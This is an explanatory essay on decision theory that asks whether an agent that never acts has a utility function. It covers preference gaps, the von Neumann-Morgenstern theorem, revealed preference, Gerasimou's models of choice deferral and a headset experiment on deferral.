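# Whether an agent that never acts has a utility function

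## What does it mean to have a utility function?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent ranks gambles by their expected number. A gamble's expected number is the sum of its possible outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Decision theorists often claim that every coherent agent has a utility function. Some economists add that behaviour reveals it, so that even an agent that turns down every offer is showing what it values. Both claims come from thinking about agents that act. Whether they hold for an agent that never acts depends on what it takes to have a utility function and on what a preference is.

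The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "agent" to mean an entity, usually a person, that is capable of deliberation and action. Because this definition requires the ability to act, not actual action, it doesn't exclude an agent that never acts.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

A utility function describes a preference relation, which records, for pairs of options, whether the agent holds one to be at least as good as the other. If an agent holds a banana to be at least as good as an apple, but not the reverse, it prefers the banana. If it holds each to be at least as good as the other, it is indifferent, meaning that it ranks them as exactly equal. If it holds neither to be at least as good as the other, it has a preferential gap, meaning that it doesn't rank them against each other at all, even as equals.

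Indifference and a gap can look alike from the outside, since in both cases the agent prefers neither fruit and may pick one at random. A small improvement to one fruit helps to tell them apart. Suppose the agent likes money, and the banana now comes with one cent. If the agent was indifferent between the apple and the plain banana, it should prefer the banana with the cent to the apple, because the apple is only as good as the plain banana. If the agent has a gap, it can still have no preference between the apple and the banana with the cent, even though it prefers the banana with the cent to the plain one.

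Any improvement, however small, gives an indifferent agent a preference, so if the cent leaves the agent without one, the agent was not indifferent. The test is less decisive if the cent does produce a preference. The agent may have been indifferent, or it may have had a gap in its preferences so narrow that one cent was enough to produce a preference but some smaller improvement would not have been.

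An agent has complete preferences if, for every pair of options, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone might have no view about whether it is better for two more people to become literate or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and it is hard to say what mistake that person would be making. Many philosophers think that rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually holds. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that people could fill in the gaps in their preferences without violating any other requirement of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods, which resist comparison, among four major challenges to the claim that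 expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

The dispute matters here because a utility function gives each option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. An agent with a gap between the apple and the banana, meaning it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them, therefore has no utility function that covers both.

### Building a scale from one gamble

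Suppose an agent's preferences are complete and also transitive, meaning that if it holds B to be at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it holds C to be at least as good as A. If the number of options is finite, they can then be numbered in order of preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, imagines a woman called Jill who lists her options on lined paper, with better options on higher rows and ties on the same row. Any numbers that rise with the rows will do, because they represent only the order.

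Numbers that only rank options can't be used to compare gambles by their averages. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But renumbering the best option from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking unchanged and raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by looking at how the agent ranks the gambles themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with holidays. An agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Now consider a gamble that leads to Cardiff with some probability and to Amsterdam otherwise. If Cardiff is nearly certain, the agent ranks the gamble above Bangkok, and if Amsterdam is nearly certain, below it. Somewhere in between there is a probability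 at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and Bangkok. Say that it is 3/4. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, and Bangkok must get the expected number of the gamble with which it ties:

u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

If the agent had been indifferent at a probability of 1/10, Bangkok's utility would have been 0.1, meaning that the agent thinks Bangkok is only a little better than Amsterdam compared with how much better it thinks Cardiff is.

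The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok gets 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, a conversion like that from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and both scales rank every gamble the same way. For example, an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff has an expected number of 0.5 on the old scale and 3 on the new one, which is below Bangkok's number on both. Bangkok also stays three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. But Bangkok's number is four times Amsterdam's on the new scale, while on the old scale that ratio is undefined because Amsterdam's number is 0. The ratio of one city's number to another's therefore has no meaning.

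The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so a utility of 0 does not mean that the agent does not care about the outcome. The numbers also do not show how strongly the agent feels overall. The same scale fits a person who would be delighted with Cardiff and a person who considers it the least bad option.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The holiday example took for granted that the agent ranks gambles by their expected number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved when this is so. Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences which obey certain axioms can be described by a utility function. It concerns a preference relation over gambles with known probabilities, including gambles whose prizes are further gambles, and it has four axioms:

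1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if the agent holds B to be at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it holds C to be at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with that probability and C otherwise.
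4. Independence: if one mixes A with a third gamble C, and mixes B with C in the same proportions, the agent ranks the two mixtures in the same way as it ranks A and B (provided that A and B keep some chance of coming up).

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks every gamble by the sum

p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

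where O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. The preferences settle everything about u except its zero and its unit.

People resist the continuity axiom as well as completeness. Continuity implies that an agent would accept some tiny risk of death for ten dollars. Many people deny that they would, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

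Independence faces a more stubborn problem, which the economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. Compare $2,400 for certain with a gamble that has a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people prefer the certain money. Then compare a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people now prefer to try for the $2,500. If they had a utility function over sums of money, their preference for the certain $2,400 would mean, after one cancels the 66 per cent chance of $2,400 that both options share, that

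0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)

Their other preference gives exactly the reverse inequality once we cancel the 66 per cent chance of nothing that both gambles share. No numbers satisfy both inequalities. So a person can have firm and considered preferences and still have no utility function, at least if we describe the outcomes only as sums of money. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such a person is irrational.

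The theorem is relevant to an agent that never acts because it derives utilities from a ranking of gambles, and at no stage does the agent have to do anything. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern*, a page on the history of economic thought, notes that the theorem deduces preferences over apples from preferences over gambles on apples, the reverse of the order one might expect. The agent has to rank these gambles, but nobody needs to have offered them. The ranking must cover every possible mixture of the outcomes, and with two or more outcomes there are infinitely many, far more than any agent could face in a lifetime.

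A later theorem, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. It concerns what Savage called acts, but an act in his sense only pairs each possible state of the world with an outcome. Some of these acts are impossible to perform, such as one that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms also don't restrict which outcomes an agent prefers. An agent that ranks all gambles as equal satisfies every axiom, and its preferences are represented by a constant utility function, which gives each outcome the same number.

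Theorists appeal to conduct when they try to explain why an agent should obey the axioms. A coherence argument is an argument that an agent which does not maximise expected utility will do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done. Such arguments usually rely on the idea of a dominated policy. A policy is dominated if another available policy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Suppose an agent pays one cent to swap its banana for an apple, then another cent to swap back. It ends up with the banana and two cents fewer, when it could have kept the banana and the money. The best-known coherence arguments, called money pumps, describe series of trades that lead agents with defective preferences into losses of this sort. They compare what the agent does with something else it could have done, and the representation theorem involves no such comparison.

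### Three accounts of preference

Utility in this theory is, as Hausman puts it, an indicator of where an option stands in a preference ranking, not something like pleasure that an agent might seek or store up. Whether an agent has a utility function therefore depends on whether it has preferences of the right form. Theorists disagree about what a preference is.

On the choice-based account, preferences are patterns in what an agent chooses. Economists call this revealed preference theory and trace it to Paul Samuelson, who complained in a 1938 paper that much of even the most modern analysis of consumers "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". A shopper who takes x when she could have had y shows that she ranks x at least as high as y. Consistency requires that, having once taken x when y was available, she never picks y alone from a set that contains both. If her choices are consistent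 in this way and she chooses something from every set of options, one can construct a complete and transitive ranking from her choices, and she will behave as if she were following it.

On the choice-based account, completeness is easy to satisfy. An agent offered an apple or a banana may always take the apple, always take the banana, or sometimes take one and sometimes the other. Each of these patterns counts as a ranking, which leaves no room for a gap. Suppose an agent wavers between the apple and the banana, and still wavers when a cent is added to the banana, but always takes the banana with the cent over the banana alone. A gap in the agent's mental ranking would naturally explain this behaviour, but on the choice-based account wavering counts as indifference, so the agent is inconsistent.

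Samuelson himself may not have wanted to do without utility entirely. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from around mid-1938 Samuelson advocated ordinal utility, which shows only the order of options, and that the common picture of him as a committed behaviourist is misleading.

Hausman objects that the choice-based account confines preferences to the options among which people have in fact chosen. An economist could then say little more about a person's next choice than that she will choose whatever she has chosen. The natural repair is the dispositional account, on which preferences are facts about what an agent would choose if it had the choice. On a version that Hausman attributes to the economist Ken Binmore, to say that Jessica prefers x to y is just to say that she would never pick y when she could have x. She can have this preference without ever facing the choice,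 just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, associates the dispositional conception of preference most closely with Samuelson and Savage, so Samuelson's name appears under both accounts. Ramsey and the statistician Peter Walley wrote in a similar spirit, though with reservations. Ramsey loosely described the degree of a belief as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, but he was describing belief, which he took to be a cause of preференces. Walley wrote that beliefs and values are both behavioural dispositions, states that can interact in suitable circumstances to produce actions. He added that he needed only the claim that beliefs and values entail such dispositions, and that there may be more to them. Elliott therefore warns against reading either author as reducing states of mind to choices.

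Samuelson's approach appealed to economists largely because anyone can observe a choice. Extending it from actual to possible choices loses this advantage, because nobody can observe a choice that does not take place. Hausman asks what King Charles would do if he could decide whether the United States stayed in NATO. The king's hypothetical choice is no easier to observe than his preference, and it also depends on his beliefs. If he had a blue button that kept the United States in and a red button that took it out, nobody could predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

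Hausman defends the mental-state account, on which preferences are states of mind that may cause choices but are not defined by them. He thinks a preference compares two states of affairs in every respect the agent considers relevant, and leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs and constraints. His main argument is that an agent's beliefs can lead it to choose something other than what it prefers. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he could still elope with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, which is plainly false.

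Hausman's other argument is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. Someone may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy cannot choose whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but nobody could explain why he proposes without mentioning that he would like her to accept. A dispositional theorist can try to handle such cases by asking what Darcy would choose if her answer were up to him, though that situation is rather different from his own.

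Defenders of revealed preference can reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking fits the choices, and that Romeo does prefer death in that sense. Hausman grants that economists may define their own terms but denies that they keep to this definition, since their explanations of share prices and their models of games rely on preferences that no choice reveals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists likewise treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices and dispositions to choose, though revealed preference still has recent defenders, at least for empirical economics. On the majority view, completeness cannot be assumed, because an agent may hold no judgement about a given pair of options.

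### Four ways of never acting

An agent can fail to act for different reasons. Suppose somebody sets an apple in front of an agent every morning. An agent with one option has no means of taking, refusing or exchanging anything, so the apple can only stay where it is. An agent that always declines could take the apple or ask for a banana, but every morning it does nothing. An agent that is prevented from acting would take the banana if it could, but a locked door or a paralysed arm always stops it. An agent with no disposition to act would take neither fruit even if nothing stood in its way.

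Some of these cases are similar. A paralysed agent may also have only one thing it can do, but there is a fact about what it would choose if it weren't paralysed, whereas an agent with one option may or may not be ready to choose if it got a second. An agent with no disposition to act may leave the same fruit untouched as one that always declines it, without ever having considered the offer.

None of the four agents acts, so their observable behavior is the same. They differ in the options they have, in what they would do with other options, and perhaps in what goes on in their minds. The three accounts base preferences on different features among these, so whether an agent that never acts has a utility function may depend on the account.

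## Does declining an offer reveal a preference?

An agent that could take the apple, and leaves it on the table every morning, seems to show what it values. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Doing nothing is one of the agent's options.
2. The agent selects among its options.
3. It selects by preference.

The agent therefore ranks doing nothing at least as high as taking the apple. The two could be tied, because an agent that ranked them equally might also leave the apple alone.

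The argument works well for an investor who checks the price of her shares each day and keeps them. She could sell, she considers selling, and she keeps them because she thinks that is better. But each premise fails for some agents that do nothing.

### Agents with nothing to select from

Suppose the agent has no means of taking the apple. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes choice with a function that picks one element from every non-empty set of options. If the agent's only option is to do nothing, the function must pick that option. The choice therefore doesn't reveal whether the agent likes apples. It implies only that the agent ranks doing nothing at least as high as doing nothing, which is true of every agent that ranks anything.

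A locked door can stop an agent from taking fruit it would otherwise take, and so can ignorance. Suppose somebody emails Jill an offer for her car and the message lands in her spam folder. The buyer may take her silence for a refusal. She could have opened the folder and accepted, so in one sense she had the option. But she never weighed his price against keeping the car, and she would not have replied even if he had offered ten times as much. Not acting therefore reveals a preference only if the agent has an alternative and knows about it.

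### Things that never compare options

A thermostat in a room that never gets cold does nothing all year. Its switch works, so it could turn on the heater, but it never compares a warm room with a warmer one. If a thermostat is an agent, some agents are inactive without having chosen inaction over another option.

Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on the definition. LessWrong's *Agent*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality, gives two. In the strict one, a rational agent evaluates the consequences of possible actions and takes the one that maximises its utility. In the broad one, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The thermostat fits only the broad definition. Another page titled *Agent*, by a group that works on the theory of agents, gives a definition closer to the strict one. It requires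 a boundary with the environment, input and output channels, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism such as planning or search that uses the values and the model to choose actions.

In the comments on Anna Salamon's *Decision theory: an outline of some upcoming posts*, LessWrong users argued about how to distinguish agents from other mechanisms. Salamon had asked why anyone would design an agent that uses concepts such as "could" and "should" instead of a look-up table or some other jumble of wires. Vladimir Nesov saw no clear distinction, since an agent is itself one kind of jumble of wires. Silas Barta wrote that one could describe even a planet in these terms, saying that it "should" move according to gravity and "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different masses and positions.

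Another user replied that an agent is an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences, and that a planet doesn't do this. A critic of this definition answered that people are made of meat, and that if a theory can be used to find preferences in meat, it should also work on a tree or a rock, even if the resulting preferences are ridiculous. The critic gave the example of a person who has just died in 3000 BC, when no medicine could revive anyone. The body has no more influence on the world than a tree has, so any difference between them must lie in their internal structure. The definition's defender accepted this and said that a living brain runs the computation and a tree doesn't, and that until a dead brain decays, one could in theory still recover the algorithm from it. The critic didn't exactly deny this, but knew of no way to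 make the judgement precise.

The planet example also led one user to object to inferring preferences from behaviour. The user wrote that, for all anyone can tell from its orbit, the planet might want to be a whale but be unable to become one.

Users of the term "agent" did not agree on its boundary, but the argument from declining has a problem whether the definition is broad or strict. On the broad definition, some agents compare no options, so not every agent selects among its options. On the strict definition, every agent does, but nobody can tell that a thing is an agent just by watching it sit still, without looking inside it or seeing what it does in other circumstances.

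The AI Impacts essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* tentatively suggests that part of a creature's inner workings counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. Suppose that on some mornings a conveyor belt will carry the apple away unless the agent presses a button. An agent that likes to have an apple nearby would press it. An agent that does nothing on these mornings, as on all others, will have an apple on some days and none on others, so its behaviour favours neither outcome and at most favours doing nothing, whatever the result.

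### Selecting against one's own desires

Some agents have alternatives, compare them, and still don't select by preference. Rubinstein and Salant distinguish a person's mental preferences, which are attitudes towards the options, from behavioural preferences, the ranking that fits the person's choices. Economists usually assume the two are identical. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who has a clear notion of utility that expresses his desires but behaves as if he were trying to minimise it. The cause may be a fault in his "operating system", a mental problem, or a rule of thumb that has nothing to do with what he wants.

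An agent's choices can be consistent even if he always picks what he likes least. Suppose he likes cherries best, then apples, then bananas. He picks the banana from any set that contains one, and the apple if he can have only an apple or a cherry. An observer could construct a complete and transitive ranking from these choices, but it would be the reverse of his actual preferences. If someone offers him a cherry for his banana, he declines, though he would much rather have the cherry.

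Few people are like this, but Rubinstein and Salant also give a more ordinary example. A decision maker receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order. He doesn't read them and chooses A because he prefers whichever file is on top of the pile. An observer wrongly concludes that the decision maker thinks A is the better candidate. An agent could treat offers in the same way, ignoring what they contain and keeping whatever it already has. Its refusals would then reveal a preference for the status quo, but no opinion about apples.

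A refusal can also depend on which other offers are available. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first eliminates any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price, and then applies a more complicated rule to those that remain. Suppose she can also stay at home, and would choose hotel C, by the sea, if it were the only hotel on offer. If hotel B, on a noisy road, is also on offer and has more stars and a lower price, she eliminates C. She then compares B with staying at home, and stays at home. She has turned down C without ranking it below staying at home, and no single ranking fits her choices both with and without B.

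A defender of the choice-based account can answer that an agent always selects by preference. This makes the premise true by definition, but the conclusion then describes what the agent does and is no longer evidence of a judgement behind the behaviour. Rubinstein and Salant remark that if we treated the agent as a robot that takes in a list of options and outputs one of them, the claim that its choices fit a ranking would have no mental meaning. It would mean only that the robot picks the same option however one divides the task into stages.

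### Four reasons to decline the same trade

An agent that has alternatives and compares them can select by preference in two senses. In the stronger sense, it chooses an option that it ranks at least as high as every other. In the weaker sense, it never chooses an option when it prefers another. The two are equivalent if the agent's preferences are complete. But if an agent has a banana, is offered an apple, and ranks neither at least as high as the other, it can't meet the stronger requirement, and it meets the weaker one whichever fruit it picks. Unless we assume complete preferences, then, a refusal shows only that the agent doesn't prefer what it was offered to what it did instead.

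Declining an offer may not reveal a preference. Suppose four people each have a banana, and each declines to swap it for an apple. Ada prefers the banana, Ben is indifferent, Carla has a preferential gap between the two, and Dev is waiting for information.

Dev's banana is worth 6 to him. The apple is worth 10 if it is crisp and 4 if it is mealy, and he thinks these equally likely. Tomorrow he will find out which it is, and the offer will still be open. The expected values are

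swap today: 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 4 = 7

wait, and swap only if the apple is crisp: 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 6 = 8

Dev gets 6 if he never swaps, which is worse for him than swapping today. He still declines today because he ranks waiting above swapping now. Anyone who concludes that he ranks the banana above the apple has misdescribed his options, which were to swap now or to wait.

Three further offers can distinguish the four. The first adds a cent to the apple. For the second, each of them starts again with the apple and is offered the banana plus a cent in exchange. The third repeats the first, with an announcement that it expires today. This assumes that all four like money, that Ada values the banana at over a cent more than the apple, and that waiting is worth more than a cent to Dev.

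| | Apple plus a cent for the banana | Banana plus a cent for the apple | Apple plus a cent for the banana, today only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (prefers the banana) | declines | accepts | declines |
| Ben (indifferent) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Carla (preferential gap) | may decline | may decline | may decline |
| Dev (waiting) | declines | declines | accepts |

Carla's row has "may" because an agent with a gap can pick either fruit. She might answer just as Ada does, and then these offers would not reveal her gap. An observer can recognise Ada, Ben and Dev only because each of them accepts at least one offer.

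### Selecting between options of equal rank

Ben's original refusal needs explaining, because his preferences gave him no reason to keep the banana. Danan (2006) studies this problem in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*. An agent that ranks two options equally might take either, toss a coin, or let someone else decide. Economists often assume that observers will see it randomise. Danan finds this hard to justify, since an indifferent agent loses nothing by just picking one, or by tossing the coin in its head. It could just as well make it a rule to do nothing whenever there is a tie.

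Observers who mistake such a rule for a preference can do harm. Danan imagines a planner choosing between two alternatives that affect two people. One person strictly prefers the first alternative, while the other is indifferent but happens to pick the second. Choosing the first would benefit one person and leave the other no worse off. A planner who treats both choices as preferences will see a conflict of interests and may leave things as they are.

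Danan therefore separates an agent's behaviour from its tastes and connects them with one assumption: if the agent likes one option strictly more than another, it chooses that option. He makes no assumption about ties. In his main example, an agent chooses between bundles of two goods, say apples and bananas. It takes the bundle with more fruit in total, and if the totals are equal, the one with more apples. So it takes two apples and three bananas over four apples, and three apples and one banana over two of each.

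Her tastes might match her behaviour exactly, so that she cares about the total first and apples second. She might care only about the total and use apples to break ties. Or she might not care about fruit at all, in which case every choice she makes breaks a tie.

Any behaviour is consistent with an agent being indifferent between all its options. Such an agent can take every offer, refuse every offer or follow some elaborate rule without ever choosing something it likes less. Danan makes the same point about utility functions. By his weak standard, a function fits an agent's behaviour if the agent chooses the option with the higher number whenever two options have different numbers. A constant function fits every agent because it gives every option the same number.

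To narrow down the possibilities, Danan develops a suggestion that Savage made in 1954, which is to add small sums of money to the options. Write a + ε for option a with a bonus of ε. Then, on certain assumptions,

the agent likes a at least as much as b if and only if it chooses a + ε over b for every ε > 0.

Suppose an agent chooses a over b whenever a comes with a bonus, however small. Then the agent does not strictly prefer b, because if it did, some bonus would be too small to make it choose a. If the agent also chooses b over a whenever b comes with a bonus, however small, it is indifferent between them.

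In this version of the test, Danan assumes that the agent always wants more money. For fruit, this means she always wants more fruit, which rules out the agent who doesn't care about it. He also assumes that tastes are continuous, so if she likes a at least as much as b whenever a comes with a bonus, however small, she also likes a at least as much as b without the bonus. This rules out the agent who cares about total quantity first and apples second. Suppose she compares two apples and two bananas with three apples and one banana. She would prefer the first bundle if it had even a thin extra slice of banana, so continuity requires her to like it at least as much without the slice. But she prefers the second bundle because it has more apples. The remaining agent cares only about total quantity and uses apples to break ties.

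The test therefore identifies ties only for an agent that wants something. An agent indifferent to everything, including money, might decline a + ε for every ε, and the test would wrongly classify it as strictly preferring b.

Danan also assumes that tastes are complete. Carla may refuse to swap the banana for the apple and a cent, and also refuse to swap the apple for the banana and a cent. By his rule, the first refusal shows that she strictly prefers the banana, and the second that she strictly prefers the apple. She can't strictly prefer each to the other, so her tastes must be incomplete. Danan admits that no real bonus is infinitely small, but he thinks a small one could still improve on experimenters' usual method of letting people randomise or delegate.

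### Buying and selling prices

If an agent refuses to swap two items in either direction, even for an extra cent, it may have a preferential gap between them, or its buying price may simply be lower than its selling price, as a currency dealer's is. Such a price difference is compatible with maximising expected utility.

Suppose a dealer wants only to make money. An apple is worth either 30 or 70 cents, with equal probability, so it is worth 50 on average. The dealer can't tell good apples from bad, but his customers can, and they trade only if they gain by it. If a customer offers to sell him an apple for 50 cents, it must be worth 30, so he should decline. If a customer offers him 50 cents for an apple he has, it must be worth 70, so he should decline again. Improving either offer by a cent would not change his answer. The dealer refuses both to buy and to sell at 50 cents, as an agent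 with incomplete preferences might, although his preferences are complete and he has a utility function.

Whether an agent refuses an offer can depend on what the agent learns from it. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) raises a related problem for measuring belief by betting. Whether someone would accept a bet depends on how confident she would be once it was proposed, which may differ from how confident she is now. The same can happen when an observer sweetens an offer to test for indifference. If Ben is asked to swap his banana for an apple and is then promised a cent as well, he may suspect that something is wrong with the apple.

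Having a machine that knows nothing about the apples make the offers at random removes this effect. The dealer should then buy at 49 cents and sell at 51, whereas an agent with a gap may still refuse both. Even in this test, an agent may refuse only because trading is a nuisance. If the effort of a swap bothers Ben as much as losing two cents would, he will decline a bonus of one cent in either direction and accept a bonus of three.

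A large enough bonus may tempt Carla too. Perhaps she would swap her banana for the apple and a dollar, but not for the apple and 99 cents. This doesn't show that she values the banana between 99 cents and a dollar more than the apple. If she has a gap, the dollar is just enough to overcome it in one direction, and if she had started with the apple, she might also have needed a dollar to swap it for the banana.

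### The puritan

The tests so far used trades of fruit and money, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from a ranking of gambles. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a puritan who abhors all gambles equally. He declines a bet on rain at any odds, and he also declines the opposite bet. His refusals reveal a preference for not gambling, but not how likely he thinks rain is or how much he would like the prize.

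Suppose the puritan prefers apples to bananas, and compare a gamble that gives him an apple with probability 0.9 and a banana otherwise with one that reverses the probabilities. He abhors them equally, so a utility function over fruit would have to satisfy

0.9 × u(apple) + 0.1 × u(banana) = 0.1 × u(apple) + 0.9 × u(banana)

This is true only if u(apple) = u(banana), which contradicts his preference for apples. So he has no utility function over fruit, even though he has a definite opinion about every offer.

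One could try to give him a utility function by treating an apple won by gambling as a different outcome from an ordinary apple, and assigning all fruit won by gambling the same low number. His refusals would then fit any numbers for ordinary apples and bananas that are higher than the number for fruit won by gambling.

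## What do people's refusals to choose show in experiments?

The economist Thomas Schelling once wanted an encyclopedia and found two attractive ones in a bookshop. He had trouble choosing between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one on sale. The psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky told this story in 1993 to illustrate choice deferral, which means taking none of the available options.

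The story is hard to square with a fixed utility for leaving empty-handed. Call the encyclopedias A and B. Schelling would have bought either if it had been the only one, so

u(A) > u(nothing) and u(B) > u(nothing)

But he left with nothing when he could have had either, so

u(nothing) ≥ u(A) and u(nothing) ≥ u(B)

No numbers satisfy all four inequalities. It doesn't help to suppose that he ranked A and B equally, because either would still have been better than nothing.

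As with the puritan, one could keep the utility function by describing the outcomes more finely. Perhaps owning A is less pleasant if one has passed over B to get it. The psychologist Mary Frances Luce found in 1998 that people sometimes put off choosing because they expect to regret their choice and blame themselves for it. But the utility of an encyclopedia would then depend on what else was on the shelf, and an observer who learned that utility in one shop couldn't use it to predict what Schelling would do in another.

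The argument that declining reveals a preference treats doing nothing as one more option. In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, the economist Gerasimou (2016) instead treats a person who defers as having chosen nothing from the menu (the set of options on offer). Only the options that people take have to be consistent with one another. Schelling takes encyclopedia A when only A is on offer, encyclopedia B when only B is on offer, and nothing when both are, so he never takes one over the other and then reverses himself. Gerasimou grants that whether such a person is rational overall is partly a philosophical question.

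### Three models of deferral

Gerasimou gives a separate model for each of three reasons to defer.

In the undesirability model, a person defers because nothing on the menu is good enough. She has a complete and transitive ranking and a fixed benchmark. She takes the best option on the menu if it is strictly better than the benchmark, and otherwise defers. The benchmark can be leaving with nothing, so here we can treat doing nothing as an ordinary option with a fixed utility, without inconsistency.

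In the indecisiveness model, a person's preferences are transitive but may have gaps, which are pairs of options she can't compare. She chooses an option if she considers it at least as good as every other option on the menu, and otherwise she defers. Carla might have picked either the apple or the banana despite the gap between them, but someone with the same gap who follows Gerasimou's rule would pick neither. Gerasimou points out that this rule protects her from money pumps, which can exploit people who have gaps and pick any option that no other option beats.

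In the overload model, a person defers when there is too much to think about. She again has a complete ranking, but each menu M has a complexity ψ(M), and she has a limit n. She takes the best option if ψ(M) ≤ n and defers otherwise. Adding options never makes a menu less complex, and a menu with one option is never too complex. In the simplest version, ψ counts the options. A former shoe salesman described such customers in a 2004 letter to the *New York Times*. His employers had told him never to show anyone more than three pairs, because a customer who saw more would be unable to choose.

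An observer can tell the models apart by changing the menu:

| | Undesirability | Indecisiveness | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees one option by itself | refuses it if it is below the benchmark | takes it | takes it |
| She has deferred, and the observer removes some options | still defers | may choose | may choose |
| She has deferred, and the observer adds an option that she ranks above all the others | chooses it if it beats the benchmark | chooses it | still defers |

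Schelling's behavior fits the indecisiveness model. It also fits the overload model if two encyclopedias were too many for him. It doesn't fit the undesirability model, because he would have bought either encyclopedia if it had been the only one available.

Some records fit two models even if they contain a few choices. Suppose a woman takes any fruit offered alone, an apple over a banana, and a cherry over a date, but defers at every other menu. She may be unable to compare any other pair, or she may have a complete ranking but find every menu too complex except those two pairs and the single fruits. The overload model would fail if she instead took the apple from every menu that had one and deferred at all other menus with two or more fruits. She would then defer at a banana and a cherry but choose once someone added an apple, although the addition can't have made the menu simpler.

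### Headsets

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people choose more consistently when they aren't forced to choose. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, each subject saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different strengths, such as a famous brand or a wireless connection. One group had to pick a headset from every menu. The other group could click "I'm not choosing now" instead.

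At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each subject, who then had to pick a headset from it. A quarter of the subjects received the headset they picked. Those who had deferred at that menu earlier lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Those who had earlier picked a different headset lost £4 or £6, so deferring cost less than choosing and then changing one's mind.

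Of the 154 subjects who were free to defer, 54 (35%) did so at least once, and those 54 deferred at nearly half of the menus on average. 71% of the subjects who were free to defer never contradicted themselves in the headsets they picked, compared with 57% of those who were forced to choose. The difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled the two experiments.

Part of this difference is automatic. A person who picks fewer headsets has fewer chances to contradict herself, and a person who always defers has none. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who picked at random from only the menus where a given subject had picked something. About 10% of these simulated people were consistent by luck. Subtracting that 10% brings the unforced group down to about 61%. The forced group stays at 57%, because almost nobody who picks at random from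 all 26 menus is consistent. The unforced group's advantage shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 4. In another experiment, with pairs of lotteries, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the forced and unforced groups, although the subjects who deferred were more consistent than the others.

The subjects also filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find making decisions. Among the most decisive third, being free to defer made almost no difference, with 70% of the forced group and 72% of the unforced group being consistent. Among the most indecisive third, the figures were 47% and 78%. Some of that gap too may be because the unforced group made fewer choices, but its size fits the idea that people contradict themselves when they have to choose between things they can't compare.

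Costa-Gomes and colleagues then asked which model best fits each person's choices and deferrals together. They measured fit by how many decisions would have to change for the record to match the model perfectly. Among the subjects who deferred, 81% fitted the indecisiveness model better than ordinary utility maximisation, and 30% fitted it perfectly. The indecisiveness model can outperform utility maximisation fairly easily on this measure, because utility maximisation counts every deferral as a mistake. The researchers say the fit doesn't prove that these people had gaps in their preferences.

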